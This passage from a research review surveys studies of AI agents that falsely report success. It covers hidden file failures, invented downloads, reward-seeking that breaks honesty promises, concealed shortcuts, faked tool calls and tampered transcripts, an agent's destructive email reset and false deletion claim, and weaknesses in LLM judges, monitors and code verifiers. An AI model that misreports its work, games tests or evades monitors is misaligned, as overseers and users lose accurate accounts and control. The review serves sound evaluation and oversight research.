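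Guo and colleagues found that when an agent couldn't open the file it needed, it failed to report this in 62.5% of runs on average. In another type of task, the file was again unreadable, but the same folder contained a readable file with a similar name. Agents used that file without saying so in 54% of runs. When asked to download a document that didn't exist online, agents invented a file and presented it as the download in 45% of runs. The researchers counted a run as honest if the agent gave any hint that the content was made up, including a hint inside the file.

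These rates depend heavily on the instructions. Many of the reading tasks required an answer in a fixed format, such as one option from a list. In three models with high rates, removing this requirement cut the share of unreported failures from 88–95% to 48–73%, so part of the problem was that the format left no room to say "I could not open the file". Telling the agents not to guess and to report anything unusual also helped, but the same three models still left the failure unreported in 25–50% of runs.

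In *Done, But Not Sure* (2026), Chen, Fang and colleagues separate finishing from reporting more cleanly. They put 20 models in control of a simulated household robot and scored each of 1,000 episodes twice:

- W = 1 if the goal holds at the end, for example if the lamp is on.
- B = 1 if W = 1 and the agent ended the episode with a report that matches the state of the house.

The agents saw only the robot's camera view and were not told whether their actions had worked. Doubao-Seed-1.8 and InternVL3.5-38B reached the goal equally often, in about 40% of episodes. But Doubao both reached the goal and reported correctly in 37% of episodes, compared with 17% for InternVL. InternVL often kept moving after it had finished, until it ran out of steps. A success rate that required a correct report would have made InternVL look much worse at the physical task than it was.

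GPT-5.4's final report contradicted the hidden state in 54% of episodes, and Claude Sonnet 4's did so in 70%. Across the ten models that Chen and colleagues analysed in detail, 65% to 88% of false reports of success came when the agent had made no measurable progress.

### Why agents misreport

An agent may report success because it wrongly believes it succeeded, because it claims success out of habit, or because it says whatever it expects a grader to reward. Training that rewards apparent success could produce both of the last two behaviors, so evidence about training doesn't establish which one explains the report in a particular run.

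Counting false reports doesn't show what caused them. An agent in Advani's data that changed the wrong booking may have mistaken it for the right one. Chen and colleagues say the zero-progress reports in their study could come from agents misjudging the scene or using the report as a default way to end the episode.

Mistaken belief explains some cases. When Smyth and colleagues gave a model a single defective proof and asked it to approve it, in some runs the model restated the faulty step in its correct form and then approved the proof. The model seems to have recognized a familiar argument and reproduced it instead of checking the proof it was given.

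Delegation can create mistaken beliefs too, because the main agent may see only a subagent's summary. In a separate experiment with six models, Smyth and colleagues either required or prohibited subagents. Requiring them reduced incomplete reviews from 342 to 195 out of 600, and misleading reviews from about 46% of all runs to 31%. But the share of incomplete reviews that were misleading rose from 81% to 94%. One possible reason is that the main agent trusted subagents that had skipped files, but the experiment doesn't test this.

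Ignorance is a less plausible explanation for false reports in the impossible tasks, because the failure appears in the agent's own context. Guo and colleagues found logs in which an agent's search for a drug dose returned "None" and the agent then gave a specific dose. They also changed the instructions, which provides better evidence. Asking the agent to be honest gives it no new information about the missing file, so if this reduces false reports, many of those reports did not come from a lack of information. It's harder to tell whether the request interrupts a habit or changes what the agent expects its user to want.

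In AppWorld, the two agent designs that Advani excluded gave habitual reports. They wrote "success" in all 2,602 runs where they recorded a status, including those that failed. Because the status never varied, it gives no information about the outcome, and the agents could have written it without assessing their work.

In a second set of runs, Chen and colleagues told the agent when its path was blocked or an object was out of reach, but not whether the task was complete. If false reports came only from misjudging such obstacles, this information should have made them much rarer. They fell by 23 percentage points for Claude Sonnet 4 but by less than 4 for GPT-5.4. Even for Claude, the share of episodes in which the agent reached the goal and reported correctly rose by only 0.9 points, because other failures replaced many of the false reports.

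The best evidence about the pursuit of approval comes from Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026). *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* tests whether a model's behaviour depends on what it thinks its grader rewards. The grader is the automated process that scores a model's outputs during training. The researchers trained the model on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and memos, that presented the grader's preference as a fact. They did not state the preference in the prompt because the model might have recognized the test and acted accordingly.

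They also had to rule out an innocent explanation. A model that learns that the grader likes finished tasks might infer that its developers like them too. The documents therefore set the two against each other. One copy of the model learned that the grader rewards completing the task while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty, and another copy learned the reverse. Both then faced the same choice between keeping a promise of honesty to a supervisor and breaking it to complete a coding task. The measure is the difference between the two rates of broken promises:

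R(grader wants completion, leadership wants honesty) − R(grader wants honesty, leadership wants completion)

Højmark and colleagues did this with two snapshots of OpenAI's o3 model from a training run that included no safety training. The difference was 16 percentage points for the early snapshot (40% − 24%) and 78 points for the late one (87% − 9%). The late snapshot mostly did what it thought the grader would reward. Mistaken beliefs about the work cannot explain the difference, because the task was the same in both conditions. A fixed habit cannot explain it either, because it would have produced similar rates in both.

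This shows that reinforcement learning can produce a model that gives up honesty for reward, but not how much of the misreporting in released agents has this cause. The snapshots came from one training run of an older model, OpenAI never released them in that form, and the honesty result comes from a single environment. A direct test would apply the same documents to a current agent and measure false claims in file reviews.

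Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), describes a related effect in a small training run where a penalty for taking shortcuts also applied to the model's written reasoning. Words associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent, but features of the solutions that indicate shortcuts became 26% more common. The share of shortcuts the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run where the penalty did not apply to the reasoning, the model mentioned shortcuts about as often at the end as at the beginning.

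The comparison run makes it likely that the penalty caused the model to stop admitting to shortcuts. However, the measurements cover the model's reasoning, not its final reports, and they can't show whether it was hiding anything on purpose. Either way, when developers punish a model for admitting to shortcuts, it can keep taking them without admitting it.

### Can training or monitoring make reports reliable?

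Smyth and colleagues note that OpenAI attributed false claims by o3 to graders that rewarded attempts for looking successful. If training caused the problem, different training might fix it. OpenAI responded by training later models on impossible tasks and rewarding them for admitting failure.

The experiments suggest that honesty learned on one kind of failure doesn't reliably carry over to another. In Guo and colleagues' experiment, GPT-5 never hid the failure when a document did not exist online, while the other ten models did so in 43% to 83% of runs. But when the document existed and the agent had no tool to download it, GPT-5 failed to report this in 72.5% of runs. GPT-5.2 had the lowest rate of false success in Advani's data, yet the three GPT-5.6 models were misleading in 93.6% of their incomplete file reviews. However, GPT-5.2 and the GPT-5.6 models are different models, and the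 93.6% includes silence as well as false claims.

In *Training LLMs for Honesty via Confessions* (December 2025), OpenAI researchers asked GPT-5 Thinking to follow its answer with a separate confession, an account of where it had fallen short of its instructions. They rewarded the confession only for honesty and kept that reward separate from the reward for the answer, so a model could keep any reward it got by cheating and get more by admitting it. When the model had lied or left out a shortcoming in its answer, it often confessed, and training made the confessions modestly more honest.

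These confessions seriously challenge the view that an agent's words are worthless as evidence. They also help separate the causes of misreporting, because a model that claims success and then confesses to failure had the information it needed to report accurately. OverclaimBench doesn't count against the method, since Smyth and colleagues scored agents' ordinary reports and never questioned the agents afterwards. But a confession can't reveal a mistake the model hasn't detected. The method also depends on honesty being the easiest way to earn the reward, which may not hold if the grader can't check confessions against other evidence, such as a tool record.

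Xu, Song and colleagues skip the agent's words and read the model's internal activity. Their system, MCAIR (2026), records the numbers inside the model at each step of a run. It joins those from the first step (*h*₁), a weighted average of up to three recent steps (*h̄*) and those from the current step (*h*ₜ), and computes a risk score:

risk = σ(w · [h₁; h̄; hₜ] + b)

Here σ maps the result to a number between 0 and 1, and *w* and *b* are learned from labelled runs. If the score exceeds 0.5, MCAIR prompts the agent to review its evidence and correct its report.

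Xu and colleagues tested this on Guo and colleagues' impossible tasks and on similar tasks that could be done. The score ranked misleading runs above honest ones 91% to 93% of the time, depending on the model, compared with at most 84% for the LLM judges they tried. Corrections lowered the share of Qwen3-8B's reports that were misleading from 74% to 16% under a neutral prompt, and from 33% to 10% under a prompt that asked for honesty. The agents already had the evidence they were told to review, which is another sign that many false reports do not come from missing information.

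The detection result is less impressive than it looks, because every misleading run came from a task with sabotaged tools or files, while many honest runs came from tasks where everything worked. A score that only detected these faults would do fairly well. A stricter test would compare misleading and honest reports of the same failures. Xu and colleagues also leave out reports that understate what the agent did, so their figures don't show whether the prompts make agents too quick to deny work they completed. The three models have only 8 to 14 billion parameters, and an outside tester can't read the internal activity of a closed model such as GPT-6.2 Astra.

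### False reports about harmful acts

Most of these experiments concern unfinished work, such as a refund the agent never issued or a file it never read. The rates above can't be used to predict whether an agent that leaked a payment key will say so, which a safety tester needs to know.

A few studies directly measure whether agents report their actions accurately. In some of Cartagena and Teixeira's runs, the agent made a forbidden call but refused in its final text, so it gave a false report about a harmful act. In Yang and colleagues' experiment with planted code, silence was much more common than denial. Neither study gives a general rate for agents that know they have caused harm.

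Agents may also falsify their transcripts. Smyth and colleagues cite an investigation by METR, an independent evaluator, of an incident in which OpenAI's agents hacked the AI company Hugging Face while trying to cheat on a test. At least 96 of roughly 1,300 transcripts contained clear evidence of faked tool calls. Some of the agents expected the scorer to read their transcripts and tried to tamper with them. Checking a report against the transcript, as OverclaimBench does, would be unreliable for such an agent unless something outside the agent's control, such as VERA's tool gateway, had written the transcript.

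Researchers could make part of the missing measurement from VERA's released records, without new runs. For each confirmed violation, they could compare the tool log with the agent's last reply and label the reply as an admission, an omission or a denial. But the user in VERA's attacked variants is the attacker, so the agent is reporting to the person who asked for the harm. Someone would have to add the variant that VERA lacks to learn what an agent tells an honest user after a poisoned email has led it to leak a key.

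## What agents report in real use

Researchers designed the tasks in these experiments, some of them to provoke false reports. Records of ordinary work can show whether agents also make false reports in tasks that researchers didn't design. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) analyses 20,574 sessions in which developers used coding agents on their own projects, drawn from 1,639 code repositories.

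### Sessions in which a developer objected

The sessions come from two collections. The first has 14,789 sessions from September 2024 to April 2026, which developers saved alongside their code in public GitHub repositories. The second has 5,785 sessions from developers who agreed to publish logs of their command-line agents in early 2026. About 12,200 sessions took place in an IDE (a code editor with the agent built in, such as Cursor) and about 8,300 on the command line, mostly in Claude Code.

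Tang and colleagues define misalignment as a breakdown that becomes visible when the developer corrects the agent or objects to what it did. GPT-5.4 read each session and wrote a record of every such episode, with quotations as evidence, which produced 29,896 records. In a second pass, the same model checked whether the quotations supported each record and rejected 46% of the records. Some of the rejected records were about behavior the developer didn't seem to mind. Others were about work that the agent appeared to skip but may have done outside the log.

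Two annotators then checked 200 of the 16,118 remaining episodes. They found every quotation in the original session and judged 93% of the episodes to be genuine. In 30 sessions, annotators looked for episodes the model had missed and rated its coverage at 1.77 out of 2 on average. The strict second pass seems to have been necessary, because with shorter instructions it kept many more records, and 27 of the 30 extra ones the researchers inspected were false positives.

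GPT-5.4 also labelled the kind of failure in each episode. In a sample of 100 episodes, its labels exactly matched the humans' agreed labels 84% of the time, while the two humans had matched each other 79% of the time. Tang and colleagues don't report accuracy separately for the most relevant label here, "inaccurate self-reporting", which means the agent misreported the status of its own work.

That label applies to 22.58% of the episodes, or about 3,640. In one of them, the developer asked the agent to recheck every part of a task and confirm that the feature worked. The agent answered that all ten items were in place and the feature was functionally complete. The developer's next message contained a database error, because a column the feature needed did not exist.

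Tang and colleagues had the conversations but no copies of the projects, so they relied on developers to notice false reports. An error message is good evidence that a feature did not work, but it doesn't show whether the agent tested the feature badly or not at all. They could not determine the cause from the log for about 48% of the self-reporting episodes. In 28% of them, the agent had also violated an explicit instruction, for example by falsely reporting that it had met a developer's condition.

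In most of the 16,118 episodes, the developer lost only time and trust. Tang and colleagues found 11 that caused hard-to-reverse damage, such as an agent rewriting a project's history and deleting unsaved work. Among episodes where the log showed the ending, the agent corrected itself without being told to in only 3%. Agents may fix their own mistakes more often than this, because a mistake fixed before the developer notices usually draws no objection and so isn't counted as an episode.

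### What the 22.58% is a share of

The 22.58% is a share of the episodes in which a developer objected, not of all sessions or all agent reports. The data leave out episodes in which a developer believed a false report, or noticed the problem and fixed it without objecting.

Let F mean that the agent gives a false report in response to a user's message, and O that the developer objects. Tang and colleagues estimate P(F | O), but someone deciding whether to trust an agent needs P(F). The two are related by

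P(F) = P(F | O) × P(O) / P(O | F)

The logs provide estimates of the first two terms on the right, but not of the last, the chance that a developer objects to a false report. IDE sessions had about 13.2 episodes per 100 user messages, and 20.36% of them involved self-reporting, which gives 2.7 per 100 messages. The true rate of false reports is 5.4 per 100 messages if developers object to half of them, and 27 if they object to a tenth.

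The choice of denominator also changes the comparison between IDE and command-line use:

| Inaccurate self-reporting that drew an objection | IDE | Command line |
|---|---|---|
| Share of episodes | 20.4% | 26.7% |
| Episodes per 100 user messages | about 2.7 | about 1.4 |
| Episodes per 100 sessions | about 17 | about 18 |

Tang and colleagues report the first row, and the other two are calculated from their totals. One session can contain several false reports, so the last row isn't the share of sessions with a false report. False reports make up a larger share of complaints on the command line, but developers there complained about them half as often per message. One possible reason is that they hand over larger tasks and check fewer of the steps. The two groups also used different agents for different work, so the table can't show that either way of working makes agents more honest.

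Between February 2025 and April 2026, the number of episodes per user message fell, while the share of episodes that involved inaccurate self-reporting rose. Complaints about false reports probably still became rarer per message, because the overall decline was so large. The fitted decline over the whole period was about 12 episodes per 100 messages, close to the IDE average of 13.2.

Even the rise in the share of false reports is uncertain, because it is statistically significant for all sessions together but not for IDE or command-line sessions alone. Command-line sessions have a higher share of false reports and mostly date from the later months, so their growing number may explain part of the rise. This growth may also explain part of the overall decline, because command-line sessions have fewer episodes per message.

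### An email that was still there

In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) had access to the systems their agents described, which the coding logs do not provide. They ran six OpenClaw agents on separate virtual machines and gave them lasting memory, chat and email accounts, and a shell with few restrictions. Four agents used Kimi K2.5 and two used Claude Opus 4.6. Twenty researchers spent two weeks trying to make them fail. The paper presents eleven case studies of failures and five of attempts that did not work.

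In the first case, a researcher asked an agent called Ash to keep a made-up password secret from the agent's owner. Ash agreed, but then revealed in a public chat channel that a secret existed, and the researcher told it to delete her email. Ash had no tool for deleting email because its mail setup was incomplete. After further discussion, it offered to reset the whole account, asked her to confirm, and went ahead. It announced "Email account RESET completed" and claimed that the secret was gone.

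Ash had deleted only the mail setup on its own machine. Its owner opened the mailbox on the email provider's website and found the message still there. Ash could not use its email until the owner reinstalled the software. The next day, it published a post about the episode that included the line "Nuclear options work". This fits a mistaken belief better than a deliberate lie, though one case can't settle the question.

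The missing tool resembles the disabled tools in Guo and colleagues' experiment, except that nobody had planned its absence. The case also shows that a state check has to examine the right system, here the email provider's server, which held the only evidence that the email still existed. A verifier that searched Ash's machine would have found no email and confirmed the false report. The tool record might also have supported the report, since the local deletion had worked.

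In another case, Ash had published the names of six researchers without their consent. One of them complained and kept demanding larger concessions. Ash removed the names from its memory files and daily logs and said that "the record is gone". A second researcher then noticed that Ash had admitted in a private conversation that it knew the person who had complained. The earlier conversation was still in the session's context, the text that the model reads before each reply. Checking only the files would again have confirmed Ash's claim.

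During the same dispute, Ash announced more than a dozen times that it was done responding, and then answered the next person who wrote to it. It had no way to mute incoming messages. A verifier that stopped at the first announcement would have had no evidence that the announcement was false, because only Ash's reply to a later message could show that.

Shapira and colleagues looked for counterexamples and did not try to estimate how often such failures occur. The users were researchers trying to break the agents, and the study did not record every unsuccessful attempt, so eleven failures out of sixteen cases is not a failure rate. The cases show what can go wrong with real email and real people.

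### What developers and evaluators publish

AI companies can also examine conversations in which nobody complained. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.6, the safety document that accompanied the model, lists "overclaiming success" among the misaligned behaviours in coding work and describes it as usually low in severity. In a more worrying internal example, GPT-5.6 Sol wrote in a research draft that an equation had been computed and verified, although it knew this was false. When challenged, it found that the script had been given the expected answer.

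To forecast how a new model will behave, OpenAI takes the beginnings of real conversations with an older model, has the new model continue them, and uses another model to label the results. On ChatGPT conversations, this method predicted that GPT-5.6 Sol would misrepresent completed work about 30% less often than GPT-5.5. Unlike Tang and colleagues' data, the sample doesn't depend on a user noticing the problem.

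However, the simulation's estimates typically differed from real rates by a factor of 1.5, which is about as large as the predicted improvement. Comparing one simulation with another should cancel some of this error. OpenAI also tested several behaviours at a lenient significance threshold without correcting for the number of tests, which makes chance findings more likely.

OpenAI's chart for its own coding work includes only more serious behaviour, such as deleting cloud data without approval. GPT-5.6 Sol behaved this way more often than GPT-5.5. The chart doesn't cover ordinary false claims of success.

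OpenAI identifies misaligned behaviour in this traffic by having a model judge the agent's written reasoning. This method may miss some false reports. In separate tests with faulty tools and impossible coding tasks, a monitor given only the reasoning became worse at detecting dishonest answers. In the cases it missed, the dishonesty became clear only in the final answer. GPT-5.6 Sol often recognized that its tools were unavailable, and sometimes planned to disclose this, but then presented unverified work as finished.

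OpenAI has since extended its monitoring to all external use of GPT-6 Astra with tools. The monitoring could provide an absolute rate of false reports in real use if OpenAI checks final answers against tool results and publishes the rate.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two versions of the same model with different safeguards, reports that Mythos 5.1 is less likely than previous models to falsely claim that it has completed a task. This result comes from an automated audit before release, so it is evidence from a controlled test, not from real use. The same document reports that Mythos 5.1 is less honest than recent Claude models when a system prompt asks it to make false claims that it considers mostly harmless, so one honesty score does not reliably predict another.

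Anthropic has also acknowledged that Claude Opus 5 "can relay claims from subagents to users without verifying them" (quoted by Smyth and colleagues).

METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists 44 cases in which agents clearly acted against their users' intentions. METR took 24 from public documents and believes most of these occurred in real use. Another 18 come from its own tests, and companies supplied two anonymously. In 25 of the 44 cases, the agent both exceeded its task and showed some element of deception. In five, it took steps that could have fooled a user who looked more closely.

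The list has no denominator, so it can't show how often incidents happen, and it depends on what companies disclose. Of the 24 public incidents, 21 come from Anthropic's system cards and three from an OpenAI blog post. That difference may only mean that Anthropic describes more incidents in detail. METR also warns that companies may have missed or withheld more serious ones.

None of the agents in the list effectively disabled monitoring or erased the evidence from its logs, so METR concludes that routine monitoring could have caught every case. This supports checking the logs instead of trusting the agent's account, but only if the agent can't fake the logs, which some agents did in the Hugging Face incident.

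Undetected false success can also distort measurements of what agents can do. According to The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests more than any model before it*, METR found that the model exploited flaws in the test setup, extracted hidden answers and tried to conceal what it had done. METR's estimate of the length of task the model could complete with a 50% success rate ranged from 11.3 hours to more than 270 hours, depending on how METR treated the cheating.

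### Why the field and laboratory figures differ

Field data show that false reports occur in ordinary work. Experiments can also measure how often they occur, because the researchers know how many runs there were and can check each one. Smyth and colleagues found misleading reports in 80.4% of the file reviews that left files unread, on tasks chosen to be long and tedious. Tang and colleagues' figure of 22.58% is a share of complaints, so the two results don't conflict.

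The two studies probably also capture different kinds of false reports. A developer may discover that a feature doesn't work by trying it, but has little reason to check an agent's false claim that it read all 240 files, because nothing breaks. Complaints are therefore likely to include many false claims that software works and few about how thoroughly the agent reviewed files.

Researchers could estimate how many false claims go unreported by taking a random sample of logged sessions in which nobody objected and comparing the agents' claims with their tool calls, as Smyth and colleagues did. This would work only for sessions with complete logs. In 36% of the records that Tang and colleagues rejected, an agent was accused of not doing something that it may have done outside the log.

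## Model judges, code checks and human labels compared

Comparing an agent's claims with its tool calls takes a person a long time, so companies that monitor agents often use an LLM judge instead. Advani found that such judges did little better than guessing at detecting false successes, where an agent claims to have completed a task but the database shows it did not. In other studies, judges have matched human labels on more than 95% of runs. Much of the difference seems to come from what the judges had to decide and what evidence they had.

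### Judges and confident closing messages

Advani gave about 300 tau2-bench runs to five judges: GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Llama 3.3 70B, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini. Each judge output a verdict on whether the agent had completed the customer's task and a confidence level, and Advani converted this output into a suspicion score. The results are given as AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen false success gets a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen true success. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect judge gets 1.

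| What the judge received | Lowest AUROC | Highest AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Full run | 0.478 | 0.576 |
| Run without the agent's closing message | 0.521 | 0.640 |
| Full run and a checklist of five criteria | 0.494 | 0.576 |
| User requests, tool calls and tool results only | 0.479 | 0.605 |
| Full run, with an instruction to go through it turn by turn | 0.458 | 0.590 |
| Full run and the benchmark's expected actions (three judges) | 0.528 | 0.632 |

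Confident wording was one reason for these poor results. When Advani compared false successes with honest failures, the judges gave the honest failure the higher suspicion score about 70% to 82% of the time, although the agent had failed in both. Advani also had GPT-4o rewrite the closing messages of honest failures to sound successful, without changing the tool calls. After this change, GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5 each changed its verdict as a judge in 11 of 45 cases.

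Wording can't fully explain the judges' poor performance. Removing the closing message raised the best judge's AUROC only from 0.576 to 0.640, and DeepSeek-R1 did slightly worse without it. Three of the judges were also given the benchmark's expected actions, which the agent never had, and still did poorly. They probably had most of the evidence they needed in the tool calls and failed to use it.

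Advani reports a similar failure on AppWorld, where no judge exceeded 0.54, but this result is much weaker evidence that the judges are poor. The AppWorld test contains only failed runs, half of them false successes and half honest failures, and the judge must decide whether the agent completed the task. A perfect judge would answer "no" every time, so it would rank neither half above the other and would also score about 0.5.

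Advani then trained a simple classifier on how often words and pairs of words appear in a run. When each system could flag 10% of runs for human review, the classifier found 72% of the false successes and the best judge found 13%.

This comparison is unfair to the judge, because Advani scored the two systems on different mixes of runs. The share of false successes in each mix follows from the published figures:

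share = flag rate × precision / recall

Precision is the share of flagged runs that were false successes, and recall is the share of false successes that the system flagged. Multiplying the share of runs flagged by precision and dividing by recall gives the share of all runs that were false successes. That share is 0.10 × 0.50 / 0.72, or about 7%, for the classifier's runs and 0.10 × 0.58 / 0.13, or about 45%, for the judge's. Flagging 10% of runs could therefore catch every false success among the classifier's runs but at most 22% of those among the judge's. The gap in AUROC, which doesn't depend on the share of false successes, is smaller but still substantial. The classifier scored 0.83 on tasks it had not seen in training, and the judge scored 0.64.

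The classifier cannot replace the database check, because its training labels came from that check. Half of its flags were false alarms. When Advani trained it on airline runs and tested it on retail runs, or the reverse, its average AUROC fell to 0.67. It also did badly on the 50 messages that had been rewritten from ones that admitted failure into ones that falsely claimed success, scoring only 10 of them above 0.5.

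Advani's result may not hold for all judges. Most of the five models were already old by 2026, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 did best in every condition, so current models may do considerably better. The judges also couldn't query the database and had to infer its contents from a transcript, whereas Setia and colleagues' judge could open files and check them directly.

### When judges agree with people

*LPS-Bench* (2026), a safety benchmark for agents that operate computers, reports a much more favorable result for DeepSeek-R1, one of the models in Advani's test. When classifying runs as safe, unsafe or failed to execute, DeepSeek-R1 gave the same verdict as two human annotators on 202 of 210 runs (96.2%). Its AUROC in Advani's test never exceeded 0.573.

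The judge's task differed between the two tests. In LPS-Bench, the judge had a safety criterion written for each case, so it could look for one kind of action. In tau2-bench, it had to determine whether every part of a customer's request had been handled correctly. LPS-Bench also excluded six runs on which the annotators disagreed, which removed some of the hardest cases.

In SAGE, Jia and colleagues had four model judges (GPT-5.4, DeepSeek-V3.2, GPT-4o and Llama 4 Maverick) label each run safe or unsafe, while a program recorded whether the agent had called a tool that the scenario marked as forbidden. Agreement between pairs of judges was mostly above 0.85, and agreement between a judge and the program was about 0.81 to 0.85. Guessing would give about 0.5, because roughly half the runs were labelled unsafe. The record the judges read included a flag showing whether the agent had called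 a forbidden tool, so their labels were not independent of the program's.

The program usually reported more unsafe runs than the judges did in scenarios where an agent pursues the wrong goal or ignores side effects. Jia and colleagues suggest that agents in these scenarios make dangerous tool calls as part of decisions that look harmless, so a judge may excuse them. The judges usually reported more unsafe runs in scenarios about supervision. The program can miss these failures because an agent can ignore a correction or leave an inadequate audit trail without using a forbidden tool.

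Jia and colleagues checked GPT-5.4's verdicts against human labels on 160 runs. Two of four annotators labeled each run without seeing the verdicts. The two annotators agreed on 128 runs (80.0%), and GPT-5.4 matched 78.1% of the individual labels.

The second of those figures is hard to interpret, although together they make the judge look about as reliable as a person. When one annotator says "safe" and the other says "unsafe", the judge must match exactly one of them, so the 32 disputed runs can't be used to measure its accuracy. On the 128 runs where both annotators agreed, GPT-5.4 gave their label on 109 (85.2%) and the opposite label on 19.

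GPT-5.4 disagreed with both annotators on about one in seven of the clearer runs, even though the model judges agreed well with each other. Models trained on similar text may make the same mistakes, and adding more of them to a vote would not correct those mistakes.

The human annotators may have been wrong in some of the 19 cases. They were students who labeled an average of 80 runs each in two hours, which is about 90 seconds per run. Each run was a conversation of up to four turns with its tool results. Labels made this quickly can't settle close cases, even though human labels are the usual standard for evaluating model judges.

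### Where code checks go wrong

Code checks avoid some of these problems because tone doesn't affect them. However, they test only what their author specified, and several audits in 2026 found that official benchmark checks are often wrong.

Zhang and colleagues, who built Veritas, ran deliberately flawed solutions against the real verifiers of six benchmarks. For some benchmarks, a language model read the verifier's code and wrote solutions to exploit it, and a second model tried to refute each suspected defect. The confirmed defects were common:

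| Benchmark | Tasks with a confirmed defect | Example |
|---|---|---|
| tau2-bench | 57 of 146 | In 33 tasks, the check rejects an agent that does nothing but accepts a near miss |
| Agents' Last Exam | 27 of 82 | A check on a list of genes doesn't penalize wrong entries |
| DeepSWE | 36 of 106 | The check gives full marks to the reference solution with one block of changes removed |

Most of these checks were too lenient. The tau2-bench result also affects Advani's test of judges, which used that benchmark's verdicts as ground truth. If some of the "true successes" were near misses, a judge that noticed the mistake would have been marked wrong. The audit counts tasks, not runs, so it doesn't show how often this happened, and only a great many such cases could explain an AUROC so close to chance.

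Other audits mostly found checks that were too strict. *From Dead Code and Static Requirements to Working Engines* (2026), which tests whether coding agents can rebuild old software from its specification, describes 28 defects in its own verifiers. Of these, 24 made the verifiers reject correct work, and only 2 made them accept incorrect work. The researchers had first blamed the model in all but one case. One useful warning sign was that several independently generated programs agreed with each other but not with the expected answer.

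*How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (2026) re-examined runs that five benchmarks had marked as failures and found that 15.3% of those verdicts were wrong. About 70% of the errors came from checks that rejected acceptable work, and the rest from broken tasks, such as a website that no longer existed. The error rate varied with the type of check. WebArena, which compares the agent's answer with an expected one, wrongly rejected 21.7% of the audited runs. OSWorld, which checks the state of a computer, wrongly rejected 14.0% because its checks missed alternative solutions. The audit found no errors in 24 runs from WorkArena, which checks fields in a business database.

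These audits differ on the direction of the error partly because they covered different cases. Testing a verifier on bad solutions will mostly reveal leniency, which a review of only failed runs can't detect.

*VerifierBench* tested how reliably verifiers written by models accept valid solutions and reject invalid ones. In all 36 combinations of model and setup, the verifiers were worse at accepting valid solutions. Most of the false rejections in the records examined came from verifiers that rejected every solution to their task.

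The VerifierBench result is worrying for automated safety tests, although it concerns ordinary tasks. A safety verifier that is too strict about how a violation must happen will miss harm. One that rejects every reported violation would give every agent a perfect score, so nobody would have an obvious reason to investigate.

Code checks can also rely on false evidence. *Do Agent Benchmarks Do What They Say?* (2026) describes a clinical benchmark in which one tool reports writing to a record but writes nothing. The grader relies on this report, so it would give credit for a change that was never made. The tool record would contain the same false report, so the error would be visible only in the clinical record itself.

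### The right result by a forbidden route

Even an accurate check on the final state has another weakness: an agent can reach the right state in a way that it was not allowed to. Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026) call this corrupt success. According to Advani, they found procedural violations in 27% to 78% of the runs counted as successful on tau-bench, the predecessor of tau2-bench. The violations included skipping a required policy check, fabricating a communication and following a wrong procedure that happened to produce the right result.

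Suppose an airline requires its assistant to look up the fare rules and get the customer's agreement before cancelling a booking. The assistant skips both steps and cancels at once, and the customer turns out to be content. A check of the final database state passes the assistant, because the database is the same as if it had followed the rules. But an assistant that skips these steps will sooner or later cancel a ticket that the customer wanted to keep.

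Code can easily check part of this procedure, such as whether the tool record shows the fare lookup before the cancellation. Checking whether the customer agreed is harder. "I suppose so, if there's no fee" is a conditional yes, so the program would need to establish what the fee was and whether the assistant mentioned it. Cao, Driouich and Thomas used an LLM judge for the parts of their framework that depend on meaning, so their 27% to 78% result depends partly on that judge's accuracy.

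Corrupt successes passed the benchmark's check and Advani's false successes failed it, so the two groups don't overlap. A company that measures only false success would miss every corrupt success. A safety verifier that follows VERA's published rule and checks the tool record only where no state check applies would also miss them, unless the test's goal names the forbidden step.

Timing can matter as much as order. *BLINDSPOT* (Asif, Mohammadi Amiri and colleagues, 2026) includes an attack in which a user relies on a manager's approval that has since expired. The agent was allowed to share a confidential file earlier in the conversation, but is no longer allowed to when it does so. The final state shows only that the file is shared, so BLINDSPOT compares each action with the permissions that applied when the agent took it.

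### Combining judges with records

BLINDSPOT runs code checks before it uses model judges. The software first replays the run and confirms that the recorded states match. Programs then check which tools ran, what changed and what the policy allowed. If these checks leave something unresolved, a judge answers one narrow question, such as whether the agent refused a legitimate request. The judge must choose from fixed labels and cite the numbered items of evidence that support its choice, and the software rejects an answer that cites none. People review cases where the judges disagree or report low confidence.

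Asif and colleagues measured what happens when parts of this process are missing:

| Evidence used | Agreement with final labels | Unsafe runs missed | Unnecessary refusals missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's final response only | 71% | 22% | 18% |
| Judges only | 86% | 11% | 9% |
| Code only | 89% | 7% | 14% |
| Code and judges | 96% | 3% | 4% |

Code checks missed fewer unsafe actions than model judges did, but more unnecessary refusals. This is probably because a forbidden file transfer leaves a record that code can check, while deciding whether a refusal was justified requires reading the request, the policy and the agent's reasons together.

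The percentages are weaker evidence than they appear, because the "final labels" come from the full BLINDSPOT process, which combines the same code and judges with some human review. The 96% mainly shows that human review rarely changed the result. The process also gives recorded actions priority over everything else, which favours code in the comparison. Asif and colleagues acknowledge that the full process is not an independent standard. Requiring judges to cite evidence doesn't ensure correct judgments, since a judge can cite the right tool call and still misread it.

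*Workerville* (Luo, Mao and colleagues, 2026) compares its judges with an independent human standard. It tests how pressure from bosses, colleagues and stored memories affects an agent's behaviour at work. It has a separate judge for each of three harms: disclosing protected information, carrying out a destructive operation, and quietly doing worse work than the user asked for. Each judge receives the tool calls, their results and the changes in the environment, along with the three most similar runs from a collection that people have labelled and explained. The collections contain 241, 238 and 477 examples.

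Three experts labelled 200 new runs for each harm, half safe and half unsafe. The judges, which ran on DeepSeek-V4-Pro-Preview, matched the experts' agreed labels on 98.0% of runs for disclosure, 97.5% for destructive operations and 95.0% for poor work.

The last figure is the most surprising, because this category includes false claims of completion, which Advani's judges could barely detect. In one run, the agent wrote that it was monitoring disclosures and preserving controls, while the records showed that it made five unauthorized transfers and sent five emails to an outsider. Workerville's judges used a newer model and were given labelled examples, task-specific criteria and a list of state changes, so the comparison with Advani can't show which of these helped most.

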